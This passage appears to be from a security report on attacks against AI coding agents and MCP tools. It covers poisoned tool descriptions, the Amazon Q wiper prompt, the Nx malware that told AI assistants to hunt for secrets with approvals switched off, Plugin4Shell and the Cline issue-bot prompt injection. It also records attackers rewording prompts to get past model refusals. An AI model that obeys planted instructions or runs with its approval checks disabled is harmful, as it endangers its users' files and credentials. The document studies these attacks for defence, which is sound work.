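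Koi estimated that about 300 organisations had lost between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use and guessed how many emails each organisation sent. Paubox, an email security company, gives 1,643 downloads in total. The two download figures are consistent if the package was available for little more than a week, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Koi's claim that the tool had earned trust over months is therefore doubtful. Downloads also include repeat installations and automated copies, and none of these sources gives a count of actual victims.

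Postmark said it had no part in the package, had not published its MCP server on npm, and that its own service remained secure. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without explanation. That stopped new installations, but installed copies would keep forwarding email until someone removed them.

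### Showing and scanning descriptions

Invariant's first remedy is to show users the full description and mark which parts the model reads. This would have exposed the addition tool to anyone who looked. But the descriptions of 50 tools can run to thousands of words, and legitimate ones also contain many directions to the model, so a reader has to judge which directions are out of place. Showing users the inputs to each call is probably more useful. In Invariant's first experiment, a user would have seen a private key in a request to add two numbers.

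A program can read the descriptions instead. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced one ten days after the disclosure. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them for recommending another tool from the same server. Many of the attacks it missed used ordinary-sounding policy language or placed the instructions outside the description, such as in a tool's results.

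False alarms also complicate estimates of how common poisoning is. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that a scan in July 2026 flagged 47 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers for tool poisoning. Suspicious descriptions are therefore easy to find, but a flag does not prove that the publisher meant harm.

### Pinning and signing

Pinning means recording the version of a tool description that a user approved and refusing any other until the user approves the change. An application can store a short fingerprint of each description and check it against the current description whenever the server sends its list of tools. Shaikh and Montaruli judge the overhead negligible. Pinning is the most direct defense against the rug pull, and it doesn't rely on the server to report changes.

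Pinning does not protect against a tool that was already malicious when the user approved it. It also has to cover the tool's code as well as its description. A fingerprint of postmark-mcp's description would have matched before and after the attack, but a user who had pinned the whole package at version 1.0.15 would have been safe. Ana can pin a package on her laptop, but the operator of a remote server can change its code without her knowledge. She also has to review each update or go without fixes.

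Maloyan and Namiot describe a proposal called ETDI, which adds cryptographic signatures and unchangeable versions to tool definitions. A signature shows who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since. This would make Postmark harder to impersonate if users knew which signature to expect. But a signature can't show that the publisher is honest, and postmark-mcp's developer could have signed version 1.0.16 under his own name.

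### Curated registries

A company can also limit its agents to servers that someone has reviewed. Microsoft recommends keeping a list of approved publishers, naming an owner for each outside server, and reviewing changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to the agent's own standing instructions. A list of approved publishers would probably have kept out postmark-mcp, since Postmark had no official package on npm. But most developers have had to vet tools themselves. Of four coding assistants Maloyan and Namiot compared, only GitHub Copilot had a marketplace that reviewed extensions.

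A trusted publisher can still lose control of its package. In November 2025, a self-spreading program that steals tokens infected the MCP server package of Postman, a well-known maker of developer tools unrelated to Postmark, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages. Curation therefore works best with version pinning, which prevents an approved server from updating automatically. Curation also has to cover every way a tool can reach the agent, including settings that come with a repository.

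### Isolating servers

Shadowing works because the model reads every server's descriptions together. Invariant proposes stricter boundaries and data flow controls between servers, and again recommends its own products. If Ana ran the converter and GitHub's server in separate sessions, the converter's description could not affect how the agent used GitHub.

Isolating servers is less convenient, because people connect several so that an agent can combine them. Isolation also leaves each server with the rights it already has. Postmark-mcp, for example, copied the emails without a second server, and the GitHub leak didn't involve a poisoned tool. A sandbox for running tools doesn't separate their descriptions either. Shaikh and Montaruli note that the smolagents framework can confine the code it runs, but the poisoned text still reaches the model.

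### Who should check

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of LangChain, the most widely used of the frameworks, said their library should pass on exactly what a server supplies. Microsoft said an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers but promised to explain the risk more clearly. The maintainers of MCP's own development kit said the application should review tool calls.

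The vendors have a good argument when the malicious server runs on the user's own machine. Installing a package runs its code with the user's full permissions, as *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes, so the publisher can steal an SSH key without going through a model. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package that imitated an official database server and sent out information about the computer as soon as someone installed it.

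The argument is much weaker for remote servers. Their operators can't open Ana's files, but a poisoned description can lead her agent to open them and send the contents. Frameworks handle the description before the model reads it, so they are a sensible place to compare it with the approved version, even if someone else judges its content.

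## The Amazon Q extension compromise of July 2025

In July 2025 an attacker gained access to the source code of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, and added instructions for an agent to delete developers' files and cloud resources. Amazon Web Services (AWS) then shipped those instructions in an official release. Amazon Q's users had installed the genuine product from its real publisher, unlike people who installed postmark-mcp, who had trusted an impostor.

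The compromised product was the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs since the extension joined the editor's marketplace. This cumulative total doesn't show how many people received the compromised version.

The case involved two kinds of credential, which press accounts often fail to distinguish. The first was a GitHub token held by AWS's build system. The attacker stole it by conventional means, without misleading a language model. The second was the logins on each developer's own computer. The attacker never held these, but planted the text to make an agent misuse them.

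### The token in the build system

AWS keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository and builds it with CodeBuild, its own service for compiling and testing software. CodeBuild needs a GitHub credential to fetch the code and set up automatic builds. In a bulletin on the weakness, AWS (2025) explains that if a project was set to build every pull request automatically, code in an unmerged pull request could extract the credential from the build computer's memory.

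The same thing could happen to Ana and Ben. If Tidemark's tests start automatically with every pull request, a stranger's code runs before either of them has looked at it. If the computer running the tests also holds a token with write access, the stranger can steal the token and change Tidemark directly.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the stolen token "inappropriately scoped", because it let its holder commit code that would automatically go into a release. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, wrote on the blog mbgsec (2025) that the token gave write access to three AWS developer tools, including Amazon Q. According to AWS, the attacker also gained access to the repository of the AWS SDK for .NET, a library for programs that use AWS services.

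AWS learned of the CodeBuild weakness from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and discovered the theft while investigating their report.

According to AWS, the stolen token let the attacker commit the planted code without a reviewer's approval. If so, closer reading of outsiders' pull requests would not have helped. Matt Moore of the software security company Chainguard suggested to The Stack that stronger branch protections might have, since these can require a second person's approval before anyone changes the main code. Corey Quinn, a longtime critic of AWS, instead summed up the incident in Last Week in AWS as a hacker submitting a pull request that AWS merged, which makes it sound like careless review.

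### From the commits to the fix

The first public report was 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Bargury then worked out the sequence of events from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity that keeps a record of items users later delete. The times below come from Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, except the last, which is when AWS published its bulletin, converted to UTC.

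| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | The attacker's account posts an issue calling Amazon Q deceptive and useless |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The account commits a file containing the planted instructions |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The account changes the packaging script so that the release will include them |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request reverses the change to the packaging script |
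| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0, without the planted code |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its report |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin (the evening of 23 July in California) |

The planted code was in the repository for four days before the release of version 1.84.0. It took effect only in production builds, so ordinary tests would not have revealed it. Version 1.84.0 was the current version for about 31 hours.

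Many press accounts date the fix to 24 July. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, writes that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that Amazon released the clean version the next day. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* also dates the fix to a day after Amazon's public acknowledgement. The release record contradicts both. The error probably comes from AWS's bulletin, which describes the fix without dating it. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious potentially disk wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* dates the removal to 18 July, as Bargury does.

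AWS replaced the malicious version quickly but published no warning for more than four days, during which people who still had 1.84.0 had no public notice telling them to remove it. Dating the fix to 24 July would wrongly suggest that AWS left the version in place for a week and then acted within a day of hearing about it. AWS's developers probably knew that the fix was not routine, because three people reviewed the pull request that reversed the change, which Zenity Labs found was unusual for the project.

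### What the planted instructions were for

When a developer opened the editor, the altered extension tried to start Amazon Q's command-line program, a separate version of the assistant that can run commands. It passed the program the planted instructions and switched off the usual approval requests. The instructions were to delete the developer's files, then find the AWS logins stored on the computer and use them to shut down servers, empty storage and remove user accounts.

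The agent would have had the same permissions as the developer. A developer with a small test account might have lost little in the cloud, but one who ran a company's servers from the same laptop could have lost those servers. A developer who had the extension but not the command-line program would presumably have been safe even if the code had worked.

This was not indirect prompt injection in the strict sense. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent came across a stranger's text while doing something its user had asked for. Here, malicious code started the agent and supplied the text as the user's request. Training a model to rank its user's instructions above those in a document would not help, because the planted text occupied the user's place. Either the model had to refuse the request on its merits, or the application had to insist on asking the developer. (A separate Amazon Q flaw,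 which AWS patched in May 2026, also concerned commands that ran without the user's consent, as SC Media reported.)

Moore argued that the incident was a credential leak that led to a supply chain attack, which is an attack on users through software they already trust. "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait," he told The Stack. The attacker made a similar point, saying that the same access would have allowed ordinary deletion commands or a program that steals information, according to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*.

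Moore is right about how the attacker got in, and an attacker who can put code into an extension doesn't need an agent to delete files. But with an agent, a few sentences of plain English can replace a program that searches for cloud logins and works out how to use each one, and a scanner built to recognise malicious programs may miss them. Bargury told SC Media that coding agents run with high privileges on a laptop their owner does not control. That comment is about what happens after the attacker gets in, and it is compatible with Moore's.

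### Whether the code ran

AWS changed its account over two days. Its first statement described only an attempted modification of the code. On 25 July, AWS confirmed that the malicious code had gone out with the extension, but said a syntax error had stopped it from executing. Wiz, a cloud security company, says the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The Stack also reports that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' computers.

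Most of this disagreement is about what "executing" means. AWS supplied the description in NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. According to that description, the code runs when the extension starts, but the error prevents it from successfully calling Amazon Q's command-line program. So the extension ran the attacker's code, but the code never got the agent to act. Wiz's wording is closer to this description than AWS's bulletin, which gave the impression that nothing had run at all.

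AWS rated the flaw 5.1 out of 10, or medium severity. The score reflects the broken code that AWS shipped, not what the attacker could have shipped with the same token.

The attacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", and claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning. The angry issue posted that morning is consistent with a protest, and The Stack considers the error probably intentional. But the only direct evidence of that is the attacker's own claim, and the error could have been an accidental typo even if the attack was a protest.

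AWS said it had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted". Quinn objected that AWS couldn't know this, because the instructions told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's own computer, which AWS could not see. The objection was fair against the first statement, in which AWS didn't explain how it knew. It is weaker against the later explanation, because every copy of version 1.84.0 contained the same error, and AWS could find that by reading the code. None of the public accounts identifies a developer who lost anything, so AWS is probably right that the planted instructions did no damage.

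What else the attacker did with the token remains unclear. The attacker told 404 Media that they submitted a pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access" and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Bargury searched GH Archive for activity by the attacker's known account in the repository that month and found none. A follow-up on mbgsec also reported no deleted pull requests from June. The attacker may have used a different account or invented the date. They were at least interested in AWS by 13 June, when the known account created a repository that tried to obtain access to an AWS role.

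Bargury asked AWS five questions through The Stack, including when the attacker stole the token, exactly what it permitted, and which other repositories had the same weakness. AWS did not answer them in its bulletins. The attacker's account and its repositories have since disappeared from GitHub, and The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing related pull requests, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what happened.

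AWS revoked the token and made it harder for a build to read credentials from memory. It also advised customers either to avoid building strangers' pull requests automatically or to set a filter so that only trusted users could start a build. More generally, it advised them to revoke write permissions "unless absolutely necessary".

### CodeBreach

The incident prompted Wiz to look for the same weakness in AWS's other projects. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes four public AWS repositories that built pull requests automatically. All four already had the kind of filter AWS recommended, with a list of approved maintainers. But the filters did not require an exact match, and Wiz obtained a GitHub account that they accepted as a maintainer's.

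Wiz used this account on one of the four, the AWS SDK for JavaScript, and took the GitHub token from the resulting build. AWS had added memory protection after the Amazon Q incident, but it did not cover one of the processes that held the token.

The token was a classic personal access token belonging to an automated account that publishes the library's releases and had administrator rights over the repository. The token's permissions were narrower than the account's, but its repo scope covered managing collaborators, so Wiz could make one of its own accounts an administrator. An attacker could then have changed the main code, approved any pull request and taken the repository's stored secrets. The token also gave control over several related repositories, three of them private. Wiz stopped there and reported the problem on 25 August 2025.

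Wiz reports that 66% of cloud environments contain the JavaScript SDK. The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, also uses it and was running a version published only 18 days earlier. Wiz concludes that a malicious release could have threatened every AWS account.

That conclusion is a projection. Wiz demonstrated control of the repository but not of a release, and a bad version would have had to go unnoticed until the Console adopted it. Still, AWS had shipped a malicious version of Amazon Q to users only a month before.

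AWS corrected the filters and revoked the token within 48 hours, and extended the memory protection in September. It also added a control that blocks a build until an authorised person approves it in a pull request comment. Wiz published its findings on 15 January 2026. AWS's bulletin of the same day, *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), attributes the flaw to the settings of the four projects rather than to CodeBuild. It reports that nobody had introduced malicious code, AWS's logs showed no earlier use of the flaw, and no customer was affected.

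Wiz considers the memory protection insufficient because the credentials remain in the build computer's memory, where an attacker with a further exploit could reach them. It recommends keeping untrusted code out of any build that holds powerful credentials and giving each project its own fine-grained token. Such a token, if stolen from the JavaScript SDK's build, would not have also given access to the private repositories.

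### The Nx packages

On 26 August 2025, the day after Wiz's report to AWS, another attacker got malicious code past a build pipeline and into a widely used tool. This time the code worked, and it used developers' AI assistants to help find things to steal.

Nx is a software build system with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity*, by Juri Strumpflohner, gives the Nx team's account of the attack. A flaw in a workflow that checked pull request titles let outsiders run commands through the title. The workflow's token had write access to the whole repository because of an old GitHub default. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left existing ones unchanged. The attacker used the token to run altered code in the publishing workflow and stole the key for publishing Nx on npm. As in the Amazon Q case, no agent was involved in stealing the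 production credential.

The malicious packages were on npm for four hours. When a developer installed one, it collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables, and uploaded them to a new public repository in the developer's GitHub account. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it turned off approval requests where possible and prompted the assistant to list files that might be worth stealing. The assistant again received the prompt as a request from its user.

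The figures below come from two analyses of the stolen data that appeared on GitHub: Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025). GitGuardian is a company that detects leaked secrets.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims in the first wave | More than 1,700 users | 1,079 systems with at least one leaked secret |
| Distinct secrets leaked | More than 2,000 | 2,349 |
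| Victims with an AI assistant installed | About half | 33% |
| AI searches that worked | Under a quarter | 95 of 366 systems (26%) |
| Private repositories later made public | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |

The two firms arrived at nearly the same rate, which is reassuring because they used different samples and counted different things. Wiz counted an AI search as successful if it led to stolen data, while GitGuardian counted the systems on which the assistant wrote the list it had been asked for.

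The AI assistants contributed little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files that the AI searches had selected. Most of the other stolen secrets came from the ordinary part of the malware, which searched directly in the places where developers keep tokens.

GitGuardian attributes much of the failure to some models' refusal to carry out what looked like credential theft, and calls this a valuable, if unintended, security control. Almost a quarter of the requests to Claude ended in refusal, and one of the prompts the attacker reworded during the attack drew more refusals. But Wiz's breakdown also includes many mundane causes. Some assistants had no credit left or no working login. Gemini's default settings kept it inside the current project folder in almost a quarter of its runs. Other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the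 same 14 or 15 harmless files. An attacker could fix several of these problems with a little more testing, so the low success rate is weak evidence that similar attacks would fail.

### After the tokens leaked

GitHub took down the repositories containing the stolen data, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours later. In the meantime, the attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which required more than read permission because it changed the repositories' settings. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them organisations, and one organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed.

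Private code often contains more credentials. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in the newly public repositories, 11,168 of them valid. GitHub eventually revoked the stolen tokens in bulk, but about 5% of those from the first wave still worked afterwards. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most said they were hearing of their exposure for the first time.

At least one breach went much further. Attackers got from a developer's computer to full administrator access in a company's cloud in less than 72 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). Wiz's *Exploitation of s1ngularity exposed cloud keys for lateral movement* traces the intrusion to an Nx package. The attackers used a stolen GitHub token to explore the company's repositories and extract secrets from its build pipeline, then moved into its AWS account.

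According to both accounts, a language model helped collect the credentials. The model's contribution is doubtful, because Wiz's own analysis shows that the malware extracted GitHub tokens directly and used the assistants only to look for additional files.

The last step, into AWS, exploited OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm a program's identity to another. AWS relies on GitHub to confirm that a request comes from a particular company's workflow, then issues credentials that soon expire, so the company does not need to store a permanent cloud key in its pipeline. Moore had recommended short-lived credentials of this general kind after the Amazon Q incident. They make a stolen copy less useful, but they protect less against someone who controls the workflow, because that person can request new ones.

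Nx now also uses OpenID Connect, replacing its npm publishing token with a direct link between npm and its build pipeline, so its workflows no longer hold a permanent key that an attacker could steal. Strumpflohner acknowledges that the team's critical mistake was to let anyone with access to the repository publish to npm. Nx therefore requires a person to approve every release with a second form of identification, and to approve every pipeline run that an outside contributor starts.

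## The Amazon Q tool-configuration flaw of 2026

Nine months after AWS shipped an attacker's instructions in Amazon Q, Maor Dokhanian of Wiz found that opening a repository in the same product was enough to make it run commands the repository supplied. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-12957. An attacker could exploit it without a stolen token or access to AWS's code.

### From an opened folder to cloud keys

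Projects often include settings files so that everyone working on them gets the same tools. Amazon Q looked in an opened project for a file listing MCP servers and started the ones it found. Starting a local MCP server means running a command given in that file, so a stranger who wrote the file could choose what ran on the user's computer.

Suppose someone sends a pull request for Tidemark that includes a settings file for Amazon Q, and Ana downloads it to try on her laptop. When she opens the folder in Visual Studio Code with Amazon Q active, the stranger's program runs under her account before she has read any of the code. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* lists malicious pull requests among the likely routes of attack, along with packages whose names resemble popular ones and fake job interviews in which candidates download a coding test.

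The program also received Ana's credentials, because Amazon Q passed on all of her environment variables, which typically include AWS keys, API keys and login tokens for cloud tools. They also give the location of the SSH agent, a background program (not an AI agent) that holds SSH keys and uses them on request. A malicious program could therefore log in to other computers without obtaining the keys, so the flaw allowed misuse of credentials as well as theft.

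To demonstrate this, Wiz built a small repository with a tool that looked up which AWS login it was using and sent the result to an outside server. Wiz describes this as capturing the developer's active session. The result identifies the login but doesn't contain the keys. However, the lookup works only with valid credentials, and a program that can use keys from its environment can also copy them.

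The damage after that depends on the developer's cloud permissions. The Hacker News mentions that an attacker could create a back door in a user account, reach internal services and move towards production systems. If Ana's AWS login lets her create users, the attacker could create one that still works after she replaces her own keys.

### Why a more resistant model would not help

Amazon Q's ordinary code read the settings file and started the program. An attack didn't require the language model to read the file, choose the tool or call it, so training the model to resist injection would not have made the flaw less dangerous. Instructions hidden in a tool's description, by contrast, have no effect until a model reads and follows them.

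Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes a 2025 flaw in the same extension through which indirect prompt injection could make the agent run commands without the developer's consent. The outcome was much the same, but that attack went through the model, so a more resistant model could have stopped it.

The underlying mistake is older than coding agents. Wiz lists comparable flaws in Visual Studio Code, catalogued in 2020, and in an extension for npm, catalogued in 2021. Claude Code and Cursor have both had flaws that let a project's MCP settings run commands on the developer's computer. After AWS's fix, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that let a repository's Git settings run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no patch when the article appeared that September.

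Wiz recommends giving each tool only the environment variables it needs. A tool that queries a local test database, for example, doesn't need AWS keys. This precaution is easy but only partial, because a program running under Ana's account can still open credentials stored in her files. Preventing that requires a sandbox or a separate account.

### The fix and the severity score

Wiz reported the flaw to Amazon on 20 April 2026, three days after finding it, and Amazon deployed a fix on 12 May. AWS published its bulletin on 23 June, and Wiz published its account on 26 June.

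The fault was in the language server, a background program that supplies coding help to an editor. Wiz had examined the extension for Visual Studio Code, but AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) also lists the plugins for JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio as affected, because they include the same language server. It normally updates itself, so most users probably had the fix well before the flaw became public. Developers whose networks block automatic updates got no public notice until six weeks after the fix.

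NVD's *CVE-2026-12957 Detail* (2026) lists Amazon's own severity score for the flaw, 8.5 out of 10 (high). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026) also lists a score of 7.8 under an older version of the scoring system. Both are well above the 5.1 that AWS gave the compromised extension of July 2025, whose planted code was broken.

Nobody has reported an attack on real victims. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12957 (GCVE-0-2026-12957)* (2026) reproduces an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that recorded no exploitation on the day of the bulletin but rated the potential technical impact as "total".

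### Did the user have to trust the folder?

Wiz and AWS disagree about whether the user had to approve anything between opening the folder and the command running. Wiz says there was "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check", but according to AWS's bulletin, the flaw "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted".

When someone opens an unfamiliar folder, or workspace, Visual Studio Code can ask whether they trust its authors, and it restricts some features if they don't. The Hacker News suggests that the two companies mean different consent steps, with AWS referring to the editor's general question about the folder and Wiz pointing out that Amazon Q did not ask separately about the MCP servers.

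That resolves only part of the disagreement. Wiz also says that no trust check prevented the command from running in an untrusted folder. If so, a developer who had answered "no" to the editor's question was still exposed, whereas that developer was safe if AWS is right. Wiz's published demonstration doesn't settle this, because it doesn't include opening a folder that the user had declined to trust.

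Amazon's severity score seems inconsistent with its bulletin. Amazon rated the required user interaction as "passive", but the scoring standard lists accepting a security warning as an example of "active" interaction. Amazon may have applied the categories loosely, so this is weak evidence for Wiz's version. In both companies' accounts, the developer did not see the command before it ran.

### How much a prompt protects

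Even if AWS is right, the editor's question would have given most developers little protection. The editor asks it when they open the folder, usually before they have read the code, and their answer covers everything inside. Ana may reasonably trust a folder because she wants to edit and test the code, without knowing that her answer also lets a settings file start programs with her cloud keys. Someone who only wants to read unfamiliar code benefits more, because they can decline and lose little.

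Amazon's fix added a narrower prompt to Amazon Q that warns the developer about an untrusted MCP server and lets them inspect and reject the command before it runs. This is an improvement because the prompt concerns one action, but a command that looks routine can still start a harmful program.

The security company Adversa AI described a related weakness in May 2026. According to the company's *TrustFall*, a downloaded repository could run code outside any sandbox after a single keypress in a coding agent's trust dialog. On machines that run build pipelines, the code could run without a keypress.

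The second flaw in AWS's bulletin, CVE-2026-12958, involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A repository can contain a link that looks like a project settings file but points to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer. If the project's instructions lead an agent to edit the link, the agent changes the sensitive file instead. An attacker could use this to add their own login key to the computer and keep access to it without stealing a credential. Unlike the first flaw, which bypassed the model, this attack works only if the model follows the planted instructions.

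Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports variants of the problem in six coding assistants. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file first, then let the developer undo the change. Augment didn't ask for permission. Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Claude Code did, but they showed the link's harmless-looking name instead of the file it pointed to. Claude Code's permission prompt left out the real target even though Claude's reasoning had correctly identified it.

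Wiz reported this flaw to AWS on 5 March, and AWS fixed it on 27 May. Google and Cursor also fixed their products. When Wiz published its findings on 8 July, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not announced fixes.

Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our current threat model", arguing that the user had already trusted the folder and then approved the edit. This argument has some merit, since a developer who trusts a hostile project can be harmed in many other ways, such as by running its tests. But it doesn't justify a misleading prompt, because Ana can't meaningfully approve a change to her login settings if the prompt describes it as a change to the project.

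Current versions of Claude Code warn about such links. Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before receiving the report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, for its finding, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account.

### Plugin4Shell

Another way to limit trust is to review a tool once and pin that version. In September 2026, the security company AIR announced Plugin4Shell, its name for a flaw in how four coding agents did this.

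Plugins extend a coding agent with tools, instructions and scripts. Red Hat (2026) points out that every component of a plugin inherits the user's full permissions, and that users approve the installation without approving each component. Plugin marketplaces try to make installation safer by pinning a plugin to a commit (a saved snapshot of its code) that a reviewer has checked.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but never checked what they received. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository, whether its owner or someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, could make Git supply different code while the agent still reported the approved version. As with the Amazon Q settings file, the fault was in ordinary software and the model had no chance to refuse.

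AIR calls the flaw "zero-click". Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that was already installed. The victim does nothing at that point, but must already have a plugin whose repository the attacker controls. AIR's figure of "millions of agents" therefore refers to how many people used the affected products, not how many an attacker could reach at once.

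AIR told the four vendors in June. The table shows their responses by late September, as Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists them.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed to AIR on 17 June that version 2.1.179 fixed the flaw, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 and listed the new check in its public changelog |
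| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch the product, which it is retiring |

On 18 September, the day after AIR's announcement, none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters also found that GitHub's documentation describes a pinned Copilot plugin as unaffected by later branch changes, the protection that AIR says failed.

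After fetching a plugin, the agent should compare the code it received with the pinned version and stop if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix. The agent has to do the check because a marketplace can record the right version but can't check what each agent installs. AIR has a commercial interest in the subject and says customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. However, OpenAI's changelog supports the central finding, since it lists a new check on this step.

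### An MCP server that could give away its credentials

On 3 August 2026, AWS published a bulletin about a flaw in the MCP server for Amazon MQ, and this one did depend on misleading the model. The server lets an agent work with message brokers, which pass messages between programs. It needs a login or an access token to connect to a broker, and the model supplies the broker's address.

According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026), the MCP server didn't properly restrict the address that the model supplied. Planted text could lead the model to supply an attacker's address, and the server would then send its credentials there, even if the model had never seen them. Keeping credentials inside an MCP server is therefore only partial protection if the model can decide where the server sends them.

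OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) lists the severity as high (7.1). AWS fixed the flaw in version 2.0.24 and told users to replace their broker credentials after upgrading. Until they upgraded, it advised them not to let the connection tools run automatically, so that someone could check the address first. This prompt is more useful than one about a whole folder, because Amazon's broker addresses follow a known pattern that a person can check against, or a program can check automatically.

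Checks inside a server can fail too. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reported that the read-only mode of its MCP server for MySQL databases could let through a statement it should have blocked. AWS described the mode as a "best-effort safeguard" and said that the database account's permissions were the effective limit. If Ana had connected the server through a read-only account, the database would have refused any attempt to change its data, even after the server's check failed.

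## The Cline compromise of February 2026

In the Amazon Q and Nx attacks of 2025, attackers stole production credentials from build pipelines without manipulating a language model. At the end of that year, the makers of the coding agent Cline added an AI agent to their own pipeline, creating a possible route to their release credentials. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen Cline token to publish an unauthorised version of the company's software.

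Cline is open source and available as an extension for Visual Studio Code and related editors, a plugin for JetBrains or a command-line program from npm. Huang and colleagues ranked it among the most secure of the seven products they tested with poisoned tools in November 2025. Those tests covered Cline on a user's computer, whereas this weakness was in how the company ran its GitHub repository.

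### The issue-sorting agent

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the maintainers wanted to automate the first response and reduce their own workload.

The maintainers let any GitHub user start the workflow by opening an issue. They also gave the agent tools for running shell commands, editing files and browsing the web. The agent didn't need a shell to sort issues, and having one let it run almost any program without anyone approving it.

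The workflow inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) compares this to the careless database code that makes SQL injection possible, and advises developers to sanitise such text first. (Snyk, a security company, has a partnership with Cline.) As David C warned, language models have no fix for injection as dependable as the one databases have. Removing the agent's shell access would therefore have been a better safeguard, because it would have limited what the agent could do after obeying a planted instruction.

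### Why the token's scope was misleading

Cline had limited the agent's credentials. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the workflow's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but could not change code. The workflow also held no publishing keys. Khan found that the only other secret it directly exposed was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. With these permissions alone, a hijacked agent could have posted nonsense on issues and run up Cline's Claude bill.

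But the agent's job shared storage with more powerful jobs. GitHub lets workflows save files, such as downloaded libraries, in a cache so that later jobs run faster. All workflows on a repository's main branch can use the same cache, even if nobody set them up to share it. Willison (2026), in a note on *Clinejection*, points out that Cline's nightly release job loaded files from this cache. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting agent could therefore tamper with files the release job would later use and run code in that job too.

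The nightly job published test versions of Cline and had a token for each of three channels: the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, OpenVSX (an independent alternative to it) and npm. These tokens could do the same things as the tokens for production releases, though they looked separate. The two extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, not to one extension, and Cline used the same publisher for its test and production versions. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline put both versions in the same package.

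| Component | Its apparent permissions | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-sorting agent | Reading code and writing to issues | Files that the nightly release job loaded |
| Nightly release job | Publishing test versions | Production releases on all three channels |
| npm token | Publishing Cline's package from the release job | Publishing the same package from any computer |

An agent's effective reach is everything it can influence, including through other programs that use data it leaves behind. The Cline agent's effective reach was wide even though its token was narrow, because a token's scope limits only the requests made with that token. It does not restrict access to a shared folder or control what the next job does with the folder's contents.

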